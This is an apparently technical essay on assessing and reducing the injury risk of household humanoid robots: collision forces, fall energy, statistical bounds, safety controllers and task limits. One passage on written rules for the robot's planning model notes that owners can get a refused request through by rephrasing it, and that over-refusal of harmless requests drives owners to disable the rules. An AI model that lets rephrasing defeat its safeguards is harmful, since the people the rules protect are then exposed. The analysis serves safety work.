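The best public measurements of how hard a humanoid robot hits are in Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a safety guide from a German manufacturing research institute. The testers used a 35 kg Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands. They programmed its arm to strike a force sensor, moving about 30 cm in 0.7 seconds, which they called normal speed. They also had the robot walk into the sensor forwards, backwards and sideways at about 1 m/s. They ran each collision at least three times and averaged the peak forces.

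The guide compares the results with three of the pain thresholds in ISO 10218-2:2025 for collisions that do not clamp the person: 220 newtons (N) for the abdomen, 280 N for the hand and fingers, and 440 N for the thigh and knee. Ten newtons is about the weight of one kilogram.

| Part of the robot and movement | Average peak force | Thresholds exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Hand striking down, normal speed | 190 N | None |
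| Hand striking forwards, normal speed | 140 N | None |
| Hand striking sideways, normal speed | 130 N | None |
| Squeeze between upper arm and body | 130 N | None, if brief |
| Hand striking down, twice as fast | About 500 N | All three |
| Elbow, walking (two tests) | 170 N and 340 N | None; abdomen and hand |
| Hand, walking | 220 N | None, but equal to the abdomen's |
| Shoulder, walking | 380 N | Abdomen and hand |
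| Knee, walking | 420 N | Abdomen and hand |
| Hip and back, walking | 480 N each | All three |
| Chest, walking | 510 N | All three |
| Belly, walking | 530 N | All three |

The table lists parts of the robot, but the thresholds apply to parts of the human body. Which body part the robot hits depends on the heights of the robot and the person, and Fraunhofer IPA does not generalise about it. According to the guide, injuries from the G1's lighter collisions are likely to heal, but larger and heavier humanoids could cause permanent injuries.

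The force of the downward blow rose from 190 N to about 500 N when the movement took half as long, so a force limit is reliable only if speed is reliably limited too. The sensor also had a spring stiffness of 75 N/mm, the value ISO uses for a human hand. Softer parts of the body give way more, and in ISO's model a collision with something as soft as the back, at 35 N/mm, would produce about a third less force. The comparison with the abdomen's threshold therefore probably overstates the risk.

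### Where the contact limits come from and how people read them

ISO first published these limits in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and carried them over unchanged into ISO 10218-2 in 2025. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace them to earlier recommendations from the German accident insurers and to a University of Mainz project that measured how much slowly applied pressure caused pain on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults. For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO allows at least twice the slow-contact limit, because tissue tolerates a brief load better.

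No children or frail people took part. The limits mark the onset of pain rather than injury, so they are cautious for a healthy adult, but nobody can tell from these data how cautious they are for a three-year-old.

To turn a force into a speed, ISO treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the soft tissue. It is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed, and by then it has stored

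> E = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

Here v is the speed of the robot relative to the person, m_R is the mass of the robot that takes part in the collision, and m_H is the mass of the body part. A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F holds an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force below the limit:

> v_max = F_max / √(μk)

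The permitted energy is about half a joule for a hand, which has a force limit of 280 N and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. It is 2.5 joules for a back, which has a limit of 420 N and a stiffness of 35 N/mm.

Suppose the example robot walks into someone's hand at 0.5 m/s. ISO's model treats a hand as a 0.6 kg mass, so if the hand can swing away, the tissue absorbs only 0.07 joules, well within the limit. If a wall keeps the hand from swinging away, the tissue has to absorb up to all 8 joules of the robot's kinetic energy, about 16 times the limit.

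ISO/TS 15066 is unclear about the difference between a transient contact and a clamped one. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that it defines a "transient" contact in one place as one where the body part can recoil, and in another adds that the contact is therefore short. Many robot arms spring back as soon as they detect a collision. When such an arm hits a hand lying on a table, the contact is short but the hand cannot recoil, so it fits neither definition properly. One assessor will apply the 280 N limit for a transient contact, while another will apply the 140 N limit for a clamped hand.

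Kirschner and colleagues calculated the permitted speeds for four commercial robot arms. The formula allowed about 1.25 m/s or slightly more when they used the mass of a free hand, but only 0.28 to 0.40 m/s when they treated the hand as fixed. They did not test the higher speeds on the hand because they expected forces above their sensor's 500 N limit. At the lower speeds, one arm that should have produced 280 N produced 427 N. For contact with the back, the formula mostly overestimated the force, often by more than 100 N.

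The formula is no more accurate for the G1. ISO's rule of thumb is that half of a robot's moving mass takes part in a collision. For a 35 kg robot walking at 1 m/s into a fixed hand, this gives about 1,150 N, more than twice the highest force Fraunhofer IPA measured. ISO wrote the rule for arms bolted to something, so there is no particular reason to expect it to work for a robot whose legs and waist can give way.

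Under the looser reading, the G1's ordinary arm movements all stay below the three thresholds. Under the stricter one, the thresholds drop to 110, 140 and 220 N, and every arm movement in the table exceeds the one for the abdomen. The stricter reading is safer for a home, where people are often leaning on a worktop or sitting on a sofa and cannot be pushed back. Even after the 2025 edition, Zanella and colleagues warn that ambiguities in the limits can lead assessors to underestimate a hazard.

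Measurement avoids the formula but takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a safe speed for one contact point and one part of the body, and estimate more than five hours for three points and two parts. They consider this uneconomical for a factory that rearranges its robots often, and it is impossible for a robot that gets a new job every ten minutes. The maker of a general-purpose robot would have to measure the worst cases once, with the fastest movement and the heaviest permitted load, and then make sure no task can exceed that speed or load.

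Even then, the bound covers only blunt contact, because ISO's limits assume that the robot has no sharp edges. That assumption fails when the robot picks up a vegetable knife. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026), a study that uses pig tissue in place of human hands and fingers, could help fill this gap. It reports that energy limits suited to robot contact are scarce, and that most available data come from car crashes and concern the head, chest and neck.

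### The energy of a fall

Crash data on heads and chests may suit a humanoid better than they suit a robot arm, because a humanoid can fall on someone. In the market chapter of Prather and Keller's study, Oitzman, Prather and Little name this as the key difference from collaborative robots. The energy a fall releases is

> E = m g h,

where m is the robot's mass, g is 9.81 m/s² and h is how far its centre of mass drops. The calculation below assumes that the centre of mass starts a little above half the robot's height and ends about 10 cm above the floor.

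| Robot | Mass | Assumed drop | Energy of the fall | Energy when walking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | 35 kg | 0.65 m | About 220 J | 17.5 J at 1 m/s |
| Example robot | 66 kg | 0.80 m | About 520 J | 8 J at 0.5 m/s |

Not all of this energy reaches the person underneath. The floor and the robot's own joints absorb some of it, and the person may stop the robot before it has dropped the full distance. But even if only 5% of the example robot's energy went into someone's back, that would be 26 joules, about ten times the 2.5 joule limit in ISO's model. The whole robot would reach that limit by dropping 4 millimetres.

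The top of the robot also moves fast as it falls. If a uniform pole as tall as the example robot toppled from upright, its tip would hit the ground at about 7 m/s.

The maker can limit how hard the arms hit, and that limit holds even for tasks nobody has thought of. But for a fall, or for harm from whatever the robot is holding, the upper bound on severity has to be a severe injury or, for a small child, death. With a bound that high, R can be small only if harm is very unlikely, so the assessor also has to estimate the chance of harm.

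### Counting harm in a sample of tasks

If testers pick tasks at random from real requests, each use turns up about as often as it does in practice. The proportion of runs that end in harm then estimates w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, even if the individual shares are unknown.

Most samples will contain no harm at all, which does not mean that the chance is zero. If each run has a chance p of causing harm and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual approach is to find the value of p at which such a clean record would be a one-in-twenty surprise:

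1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3.
4. The upper bound is therefore p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true chance were higher than 3/n, a clean record of that length would occur less than 5% of the time. The stopping rule of 300 tasks without a new hazard uses the same arithmetic.

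| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the chance of harm per task | Time for one robot at 20 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 months |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 years |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 411 years |

A single harmful run raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

These bounds are loose. Suppose a pilot produces 3,000 clean runs, and the assessor assumes that every injury results in 40 lost days, the figure for hot liquids. The upper bound on R is then 40,000 days per million tasks, about 700 times the invented figure for the middle household. The pilot cannot rule out a risk that high, though it gives no evidence that the risk is close to it.

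A test with no harmful runs also gives little information about rare uses. If 1% of requests involve hot liquids, the 3,000 runs include about 30 of them. By the rule of three, the harm rate for those requests could still be as high as one in ten. The testers should therefore run extra tasks from the most dangerous uses, then multiply the harm rate for each use by that use's share of the random sample.

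Breaking the harm into steps that each happen often enough to count also reduces the number of runs needed. If the robot drops one dish in 500, and a foot is underneath in one drop out of 200, then one carry in 100,000 hurts a foot. Showing this directly would take 300,000 runs without an injury, but 5,000 carries would produce about ten drops, and position logs could show how often people stand close enough. Multiplying the two rates is only right if the robot is no more likely to drop things when people are near, and it may well be more likely to, for instance because a child has bumped into it.

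### Estimating how often a new kind of request arrives

The sum still includes a term for uses nobody has listed. Good-Turing estimation, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed in wartime codebreaking, can estimate the share of those uses from the requests people have already made.

Sort n requests into kinds, and count the kinds that occurred exactly once. Call this number N₁. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next request is of a new kind is

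> N₁ / n.

If we pick one request at random from the collection, the chance that its kind doesn't appear among the rest is N₁/n, because N₁ of the n requests are of a kind that occurred only once. When n is large, the next request has nearly the same chance of being of a new kind.

Suppose pilot users make 3,000 requests, and 60 kinds of request occur exactly once. The chance that the next request is of a new kind is then about 60/3,000, or 2%. At 20 requests a day, each owner would make a request of a kind the pilot didn't include every two or three days. A fleet of 10,000 robots would receive about 4,000 such requests a day.

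The pilot contains no record of harm or safety for these requests. A cautious assessor could assume they are as dangerous as the worst known use, hot liquids, at 4,000 days per million tasks. At a 2% share, they would add 80 days to R, more than the 55.9 days from everything the middle household is known to do. A bound on severity is most useful here because it is the only part of the estimate that applies to a request nobody has seen.

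The result depends on how the team sorts requests into kinds. Almost every request is new if "bring the red cup" and "bring the blue cup" are different kinds, while a category as broad as "carry an object" makes almost none new and groups a bottle of bleach with a cup. It makes sense to sort requests by the dangerous properties of the objects and by the people present, since two requests that match on both should need the same protection. The team has to fix the categories before it counts, because otherwise it could choose them to get the result it wants.

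### How real use breaks the assumptions

Both estimates assume that the requests are independent draws from an unchanging mix. A pilot in people's homes is not like that.

Runs in one home resemble each other. If 3,000 clean runs come from ten homes without toddlers, they show very little about homes with toddlers. If harm depends mainly on the home, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 3,000. With ten homes, the 95% upper bound on the share of homes where the robot would cause harm is 26%. Robots with the same software also fail together. A patterned carpet that makes one robot fail will do the same to every robot with that controller.

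The mix of tasks also changes over time. Owners trust the robot more after a few good weeks and ask it to do more, and a new advert can quickly make a rare task popular. Controller updates change p as well, so runs from before an update are weaker evidence about the robot people now own. The maker can apply the rule of three to runs combined across versions only if it can argue that the versions behave alike.

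People may also fail to report a bruise, or may prevent the harm themselves. If a remote operator catches the pan just in time, counting the run as clean would credit the robot with the operator's skill.

Even in professional tests, the risk estimate depends on who is in the sample. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) evaluated two cleaning robots and a library assistant in public places over three years. They point out that industrial test procedures assume healthy working adults who have been told about the risks, and consider harm to one person at a time. Parks and libraries are also used by children and older people, who may not know about the danger or be able to get out of its way.

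Sampling is still useful, but the assessor should report the number of homes, the kinds of household and the software version along with the number of runs, and should treat 3/n as the best case.

### Task success and the reliability of safety functions

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, gives engineers a scale for very small failure rates. It sorts safety functions into performance levels by how often they may fail dangerously. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to protect anyone, for example when a speed limit is no longer enforced.

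| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 to 333,000 hours |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 333,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 10 to 100 million hours |

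The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how much people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. Industrial robots have generally needed level d. Fraunhofer IPA noted in autumn 2025 that humanoids had no certified safety functions like those of collaborative arms.

The published success rates of robots are on a different scale. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

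If the robot at Mercedes-Benz attempted 60 parts an hour, a 4% failure rate would mean 2.4 failed attempts an hour. Level d permits less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the two rates differ by a factor of more than two million. It would be wrong to conclude that the robot is two million times too dangerous, because the two rates count different events. A failed task is often harmless, and a successful one can hurt someone:

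| | Nobody is hurt | Someone is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot completes the task** | It brings a glass of water | It brings a child the bottle the child asked for, which contains bleach |
| **The robot fails the task** | It drops a cushion | It drops a pan on someone's foot |

Failing a task does not necessarily injure anyone. A car part left in the wrong tray delays the factory's work, and a robot that never moved would fail every task without hitting anyone. A dangerous failure of a safety function can injure someone only if they are in the way while the function is not working.

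The success rate does matter indirectly. For the Mercedes-Benz robot to injure someone less than once in a million hours, fewer than one in 2.4 million of its failed attempts would have to cause an injury. That might be true behind a fence and would be hard to believe in a nursery, but a 96% success rate doesn't show whether it is true in either place. Testers would have to record harm and near misses separately from success, as Zhu and colleagues did in RoboRisk.

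The scale also shows why a maker cannot easily use a learned controller as a safety function. For conventional electronics, engineers calculate the failure rate from data on the components, the number of backup channels and the share of faults the system detects itself. Nobody has comparable data on the errors a neural network makes when interpreting a kitchen scene. The alternative is testing. Under the rule of three, showing a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours requires three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one robot running day and night. A fleet of 1,000 robots could do this in about four months if nobody updated the software during that time.

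### The thin accident record

An assessor of a moulding machine can look up how people get hurt on moulding machines. For humanoids, the closest equivalent is a collection of 126 events in which a humanoid near people did something hazardous. Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, gathered them from 48 research papers, 15 reports of industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos, and sorted them into twelve kinds. The most common were:

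- the robot falling onto a person, with 18 events;
- a blow from the arm or torso, with 15;
- a movement caused by a perception error, with 13;
- crushing or pinching during a handover, with 12;
- a dropped object or tool, with 11.

Two people labelled the events and agreed well. The list is a useful check on a hazard search and supports the concern about falls, but its counts are not injury statistics. The three groups of sources add up to 126, so the collection appears to hold one event per source. The counts therefore partly reflect what people choose to film or publish, and falls make better videos than pinched fingers. The counts also cannot be turned into rates, because nobody knows how many hours the robots had worked.

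Wen also looked for warning signs, such as a slipping foot or a sudden twist of the torso. In about 73% of the accidents, two or more signs overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. In Wen's model, the chance of an accident is about 0.8 once three different signs occur together. That estimate may be unreliable because every event in the collection ended in a hazard. Measuring how often three signs lead to an accident would also require records of the times the robot slipped, twisted and recovered, which a maker's own logs would contain.

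A short record without deaths is weak evidence of safety. The first industrial robot started work in 1961, and the first well-known death came 18 years later. In 1979, Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford plant in Michigan to fetch parts by hand because the inventory system was not working properly, and a transfer vehicle's arm crushed him (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). In 1981, Kenji Urada climbed over a safety fence in Japan to repair a robot and accidentally started it. In 1984, an American worker crossed a safety rail to clear scrap metal from the floor. All three men died while doing side jobs, so an assessor who sampled only the robots' normal tasks would have missed the risks that killed them.

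The most serious public allegations about a humanoid come from a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI. He sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks (1)* (2025), alleging that it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

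The blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* lists the complaint's main claims. In impact tests, the Figure 02 robot allegedly produced forces more than 20 times the human pain threshold and more than enough to fracture an adult's skull. A malfunctioning robot allegedly punched a steel refrigerator, left a gash about 6 mm deep and narrowly missed an employee. The complaint also alleges that Figure removed a safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked. A company spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel was "terminated for poor performance" and called the allegations "falsehoods" that Figure would discredit in court.

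This kind of claim about force is plausible but hard to use. Pain thresholds differ between parts of the body, so "20 times" could mean very different forces. Twenty times the abdomen's threshold of 220 N would be 4,400 N, about eight times the highest force Fraunhofer IPA measured on the much smaller G1. An assessor would need to know the movement, speed and sensor before comparing the two forces.

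The OECD's public database of AI incidents also lists the suit, under the title *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025). This entry records an allegation and no injury, so it is worth checking what each entry in such databases records before counting it.

According to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a French law firm's summary of the complaint, Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal system for reporting incidents and tracking near misses. This may be the most relevant claim for risk estimation, because without such a system a company cannot know how often its robots nearly hit someone, however many hours they run.

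The case was still at the complaint stage when DDG published its summary on 3 December 2025, and no court had tested the claims. A judgment might not settle the engineering questions, because one of the California laws Gruendel relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. He could win on that claim without proving how hard the robot hits.

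## Reducing the risk without knowing the next task

The law puts safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for use. This order has a further advantage when the tasks aren't known in advance, because the earlier measures depend less on knowing the task. For example, a lightweight arm remains light whatever it is holding, while a protective device has to detect where people are and a warning can only name a danger that someone has already thought of.

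### Safe design for any task

Each of these design choices limits harm across all tasks and costs the robot some usefulness.

| Design choice | What it limits | What the robot loses |
|---|---|---|
| Low mass and a low centre of gravity | The energy of a fall | Payload, battery life, high shelves |
| Soft covering | The peak force of a blunt impact | Slim hands, easy cleaning, cooling |
| Weak joints | How hard the arms can push | Heavy loads, supporting a person |
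| Yielding joints | The force of a sudden blow | Accuracy |
| Short reach | Which objects the robot can get at | Worktops, hobs and shelves |
| A wide, wheeled base instead of legs | The chance of falling when the power fails | Stairs, steps and narrow gaps |

Padding reduces the peak force of an impact by lowering the stiffness, since the force grows with the square root of the stiffness. Padding with a stiffness of 25 N/mm would be a third as stiff as the value ISO uses for a human hand. The padding and the hand act like two springs end to end, which together have a quarter of the hand's stiffness, so the force halves. If the example robot walks into a hand that is against a wall, and the hand and padding absorb all 8 joules, the peak force drops from about 1,100 N to about 550 N. That is still nearly four times the 140 N limit for a clamped hand, and the padding has to compress by 22 mm.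 If the hand and padding had to absorb all 520 joules of a fall, the padding would have to compress by almost 18 cm.

Weak joints limit how hard the robot can push, but the force depends on which part of the arm touches someone. Suppose the shoulder is just strong enough to hold out a 4 kg arm carrying a 3 kg load, with the load 60 cm from the joint and the arm's own weight centred at 30 cm. This takes about 29 newton-metres of torque, so the hand can push sideways with a steady force of about 50 N. At a point 10 cm from the shoulder, where a finger could get between the arm and the body, the same torque produces about 290 N, so the designer also has to leave a gap there.

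Joints that give way on contact soften a blow from a moving arm. Sárosi found that such mechanisms are among the main trends in recent research on physical safety.

The most effective way to reduce the example robot's risk would be to replace its legs with a wide base and put heavy batteries near the floor, so that it stays upright with the power off. The legs cause its worst hazard, falling, and add little to what it may do because its declaration already restricts it to level floors without steps. The maker could reply that legs let the robot step over toys and turn in a narrow hallway. Since the law puts safe design first, the maker should have to show that these advantages justify the risk of falling.

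China's first national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview in 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) with a specialist whose organisation led the drafting of one part, gives the recommended top speed near people as 0.5 m/s. The standards also call for an unloaded humanoid to walk steadily at 1 m/s or more on flat ground, and recommend that it be able to move loads of over 15 kg. A robot that meets the standards can therefore move faster than it should near people, so something has to limit its speed there.

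### A simple controller that can overrule a learned one

A fence makes little sense in a home, because the robot has to go where people live. The maker can instead add a second, simpler controller that checks the learned controller's commands and overrules the unsafe ones. Engineers call this runtime assurance. It works like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a movement for the next fraction of a second.
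2. The safety controller reads its own sensors, which measure the joints' positions and speeds, the robot's tilt, the forces under its feet and the distance to anyone nearby.
3. It calculates where the robot would be after the movement, and whether the robot could still reach a safe state from there.
4. If the movement stays within the limits and leaves a way out, the command goes through.
5. If not, the safety controller replaces the command with a simple response that engineers have tested in advance, such as slowing down or stopping.
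6. The learned controller gets control back only when the danger has passed, possibly after a person has confirmed this.

The third step matters because a controller that waits until the robot has crossed a limit acts too late. For balance, engineers can use the capture point, the place where the robot would have to put its foot to come to rest. In a simple model, its distance ahead of the centre of mass is

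> d = v√(h/g),

where v is the speed of the centre of mass, h its height and g is 9.81 m/s². For the example robot walking at 0.5 m/s, with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, d is about 15 cm. If someone pushes it and its speed rises to 1.5 m/s, d is about 45 cm. The safety controller can check whether a foot can reach that spot without knowing why the robot is walking.

Prather and Keller's study mentions the capture point among several existing measures of balance. According to its stability chapter, general-purpose robots need measures that apply to any task, because nobody can test every action. The chapter also notes that most current measures describe only the present moment, but a safety controller has to predict the next few moments as well.

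Agility Robotics arrived at this arrangement in stages, according to its *Built for the Real World*. Its humanoid Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over when it lost communication with the controller. Later versions carry a separate industrial computer that can intervene if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Automation World reports that this computer's safety functions meet performance level d, the usual level for industrial robots. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby and has kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers.

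Agility designed its next model, Digit 5, to work without the barriers. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes how the robot watches for people and then moves out of their way, stops or sits down. In its June announcement, NVIDIA (2026), the chip company that supplies part of the computing platform, listed final third-party certification as a step still to come.

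Detecting people is the least reliable step. A laser scanner can reliably measure the distance to the nearest object, but a robot that treated every object as a person could never approach a table. To tell tables from people, the robot probably needs a learned vision system. Suppose that system misses one approach in 1,000 and people approach the robot ten times an hour. It would then miss someone about once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times as often as level d allows for a dangerous failure. Making the computer that receives the signal more reliable would not reduce the number of misses.

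Distance limits also have to allow for people's movement. Suppose someone walks towards the example robot at 1.6 m/s, the speed commonly assumed in machinery standards. If the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to sit down, the person covers 2.7 metres in that time. The robot moves another 0.2 metres before it stops walking, and could fall on anyone within 1.63 metres, its own height. It therefore has to react when the person is about 4.5 metres away. The two-metre limit in its declaration leaves only 37 cm beyond the reach of a fall, a distance the person covers in less than a quarter of a second.

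A safety controller can enforce speed and distance because it can measure both and compare them with a limit. Nobody can write a similar limit for whether a request is sensible, because hazards that depend on context do not show in the arm's movement. To recognise them, a safety controller would need a model of the world much like the learned controller's, with the same kinds of error. The maker can make a few of these hazards measurable, for example by putting a temperature sensor in the hand, but no ordinary sensor would identify bleach in a lemonade bottle.

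### When stopping makes the robot fall

The safety controller also needs a safe state to switch to. For an arm bolted to the floor, that means stopped, with the power off and the brakes on. A two-legged robot may fall over in the same state. Prather and Keller's stability chapter says people should assume that even a pose with locked joints is unstable.

A category 0 stop cuts a machine's power at once, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under power and then cuts it. Digit has a category 1 stop, but before the power is cut, a humanoid also has to reach a position it can stay in without power, such as sitting or kneeling.

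Once the robot begins to fall, it has little time to lower itself. A uniform pole as tall as the example robot, released from rest at a five-degree lean, hits the floor after about 1.2 seconds. The robot therefore has to start lowering itself while it can still balance, and the right response depends on what has failed.

| What goes wrong | Possible response | Why it might not work |
|---|---|---|
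| The learned controller gives a dangerous command | Stand on both feet, then sit | The robot may be in the middle of a step |
| The main computer crashes | A second computer lowers the robot | That computer needs its own balance software |
| The battery runs low | Sit down while there is still enough charge | The charge estimate may be wrong |
| A leg motor fails | Lower the robot with the other joints, away from people | The remaining joints may be too weak |
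| All power fails | Let the motors act as brakes so that the robot sinks slowly | The robot can still tip over sideways |

A safety controller is much harder to keep simple for a humanoid than for an arm. An arm's fallback is a brake, but a humanoid's may need sensors, working motors, power and balance software, any of which could be the part that has just failed. Prather and Keller say that balancing is therefore part of the safety system. They add that failures per hour are a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall on a slippery floor even when every component is working. They recommend also analysing situations that the robot cannot handle, as developers of self-driving cars do.

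The stability chapter suggests several ways to limit the harm. When someone comes close, the robot could stand almost motionless with both feet on the ground, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person. It could also keep a zone around itself clear, with a radius equal to its height and a shape that changes with its direction and speed. The chapter offers this zone as an example of a design solution, not as a proposed requirement. It also mentions soft contact points, air bags, and overhead gantries in hazardous areas. A gantry might be practical above one workstation but is unlikely to be practical throughout a flat.

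ISO 25785-1, the planned standard for robots that balance actively, may eventually answer some of these questions. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. Fraunhofer IPA does not expect publication until 2028. The group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. *ISO 25785 Humanoid Safety Standards*, from the unofficial website Humanoid Liability, says the standard covers controlled descent and clear zones for falls, but designers should not rely on that summary.

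When a robot's tasks are open-ended, its safe state also depends on what it is doing. Sitting down is sensible when its hands are empty but dangerous when it is holding a pan of hot oil. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that industrial teams must define approved exit states for when a robot loses its permission to act. A factory team can define these for each job, but the maker of a home robot needs a few general exit states, such as putting the load on the nearest clear surface before sitting. The maker should also bar any load that the robot could not safely hold through a stop.

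### Limiting what the robot may do

The maker can also release tasks one at a time, keeping each one locked until the maker has assessed it and then unlocking it with an update. Much of the ordinary method then works again, because each task has a known movement, load and place. This approach also fits the stricter reading of the Machinery Regulation's rules on new skills.

Testing every task takes a long time. If a task causes no harm in 3,000 runs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it causes harm less than once in 1,000 attempts. At five minutes a run, testing 100 tasks this way would take 25,000 robot-hours, or 125 days for ten robots working 20 hours a day. These runs would not test what happens when one task interrupts another, and 100 tasks form 4,950 pairs. Prather and Keller's study describes the same difficulty with setting a safety threshold for each task. Such thresholds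 are a useful first step, but there are more possible combinations than anyone can test, and good results in standard tests do not prove that a robot will do well at real work.

Barring a robot from certain rooms is relatively easy to enforce. If the robot has a reliable map, the maker can keep it out of the kitchen and nursery whatever an owner asks. This keeps it away from many dangerous objects at once, but also prevents it from doing anything people want done in those rooms. The restriction doesn't help if someone leaves a dangerous object, such as bleach, in a room the robot can enter.

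The maker can list either the objects the robot may not touch or the objects it may. A list of permitted objects is safer because the robot leaves anything unfamiliar alone, but the robot can still misidentify objects. Suppose 1% of requests involve a forbidden object and the robot mistakes 1% of those for permitted ones. An owner who makes 20 requests a day would see such a mistake about every 500 days, but a fleet of 10,000 robots would make about 20 a day. A list of permitted objects also makes the robot less general, because owners keep bringing home new things.

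A remote human supervisor can judge whether a request is sensible, which a safety controller cannot. The supervisor might notice that the glass is for a child and ask what is in the bottle. But people react slowly, connections fail, and a supervisor sees only what the cameras show. If the robot starts to topple, the supervisor has about a second to notice, decide and act, including the delay on the line. The maker should therefore use supervisors to approve unusual requests and leave falls and collisions to the safety controller. Supervision also costs money for every hour of use and lets a stranger see into the home.

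### Written rules for the robot's model

Developers can also write a set of rules, sometimes called a constitution, for the model that plans the robot's actions. They can train the model on the rules, include them in its instructions, or have a second model check each proposed action against them. Unlike a list of tasks, a rule such as "do not give a child anything that could be poisonous" applies to requests nobody has anticipated.

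Sermanet and colleagues tested this in 2025 alongside their ASIMOV benchmark. They generated rules from similar images and injury reports, then amended them automatically to make them more nuanced. With the best generated constitution, the model's judgements agreed with people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with rules written by people.

With that error rate, the rules could help but would not be a reliable safeguard. If the model let one dangerous request in six through, the rules would prevent most of the harm from such requests. But people tend to rephrase a request when a machine refuses it. If each wording had an independent one-in-six chance of getting through, an owner would succeed about half the time within four attempts. The model would also refuse some harmless requests, and if this happened often, owners would look for a way to turn the rules off.

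Judging requests correctly is not enough, because several failures in the 2026 RoboRisk tests came from how a model carried out a request that was safe in itself. An assessor also has to look at both harm and completed tasks, because a rule can produce a perfect safety score by making the robot useless.

Written rules are most useful for hazards that depend on what an action means in context, which physical limits do not reduce. An assessor can count the rules as lowering the risk if tests on the actual robot support this, but should not treat them as a safety function or use them to justify removing a physical limit.

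### Why warnings carry too much of the load

Manuals for current humanoids set minimum distances and ban use near children, relying heavily on the last step in the legal order, partly because the earlier steps are unfinished. Because humanoids had no certified safety functions in autumn 2025, Fraunhofer IPA's list of workplace measures includes training and safety shoes as well as fences, sensors, and software limits on speed and force. The institute recommends combining measures, starting with cautious settings, and relaxing them only after good experience.

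Relying on instructions and warnings is reasonable in a factory, where an employer can train everyone and send home anyone who isn't dressed safely. A home has visitors who have not read the manual and toddlers who can't read. Warnings are also least effective for a robot with no fixed set of tasks, because the maker has to warn about dangers it has not thought of. A general warning such as "Do not use for dangerous tasks" leaves the owner to assess the risk of each task.

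A warning costs the maker almost nothing and leaves every advertised function intact, whereas a weaker arm or a slower walk is visible in every demonstration. To check whether the maker has used warnings in place of safer design, an assessor can cross out every warning in the file and see which risks are still acceptable. If very few are, the maker probably has.

### What is left of the example robot

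Suppose the maker keeps the legs and applies all these measures to the example robot.

| Hazard | Main measures | Risk that remains | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot falls on someone | Clear zone; sitting down when people approach | A child runs in, or a leg fails suddenly | Working beside people |
| An arm hits or squeezes someone | Weak joints, padding, speed limit | Injuries to the eyes, or to fingers near a joint | Heavy or fast work |
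| Hot liquid | Temperature sensor; no access to the kitchen | Hot tea in a flask with a cool outside | Cooking and serving hot drinks |
| Poison | List of permitted objects; written rules | Bleach in a lemonade bottle | Fetching medicines, most cleaning |
| Blades | List of permitted objects | A knife wrapped in a towel | Preparing food, washing up |
| A sudden stop with a load | Putting the load down first | No clear surface within reach | Carrying anything that spills |

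The fall zone restricts the robot most. A circle with a radius of 1.63 metres covers 8.3 square metres, or about 40% of a four-by-five-metre living room. If the robot also has to sit down before a walking adult reaches that circle, it needs 4.5 metres of warning, which is more than most rooms allow. The robot could tidy cushions and toys while everyone is out, but in the evening it would spend most of its time sitting down.

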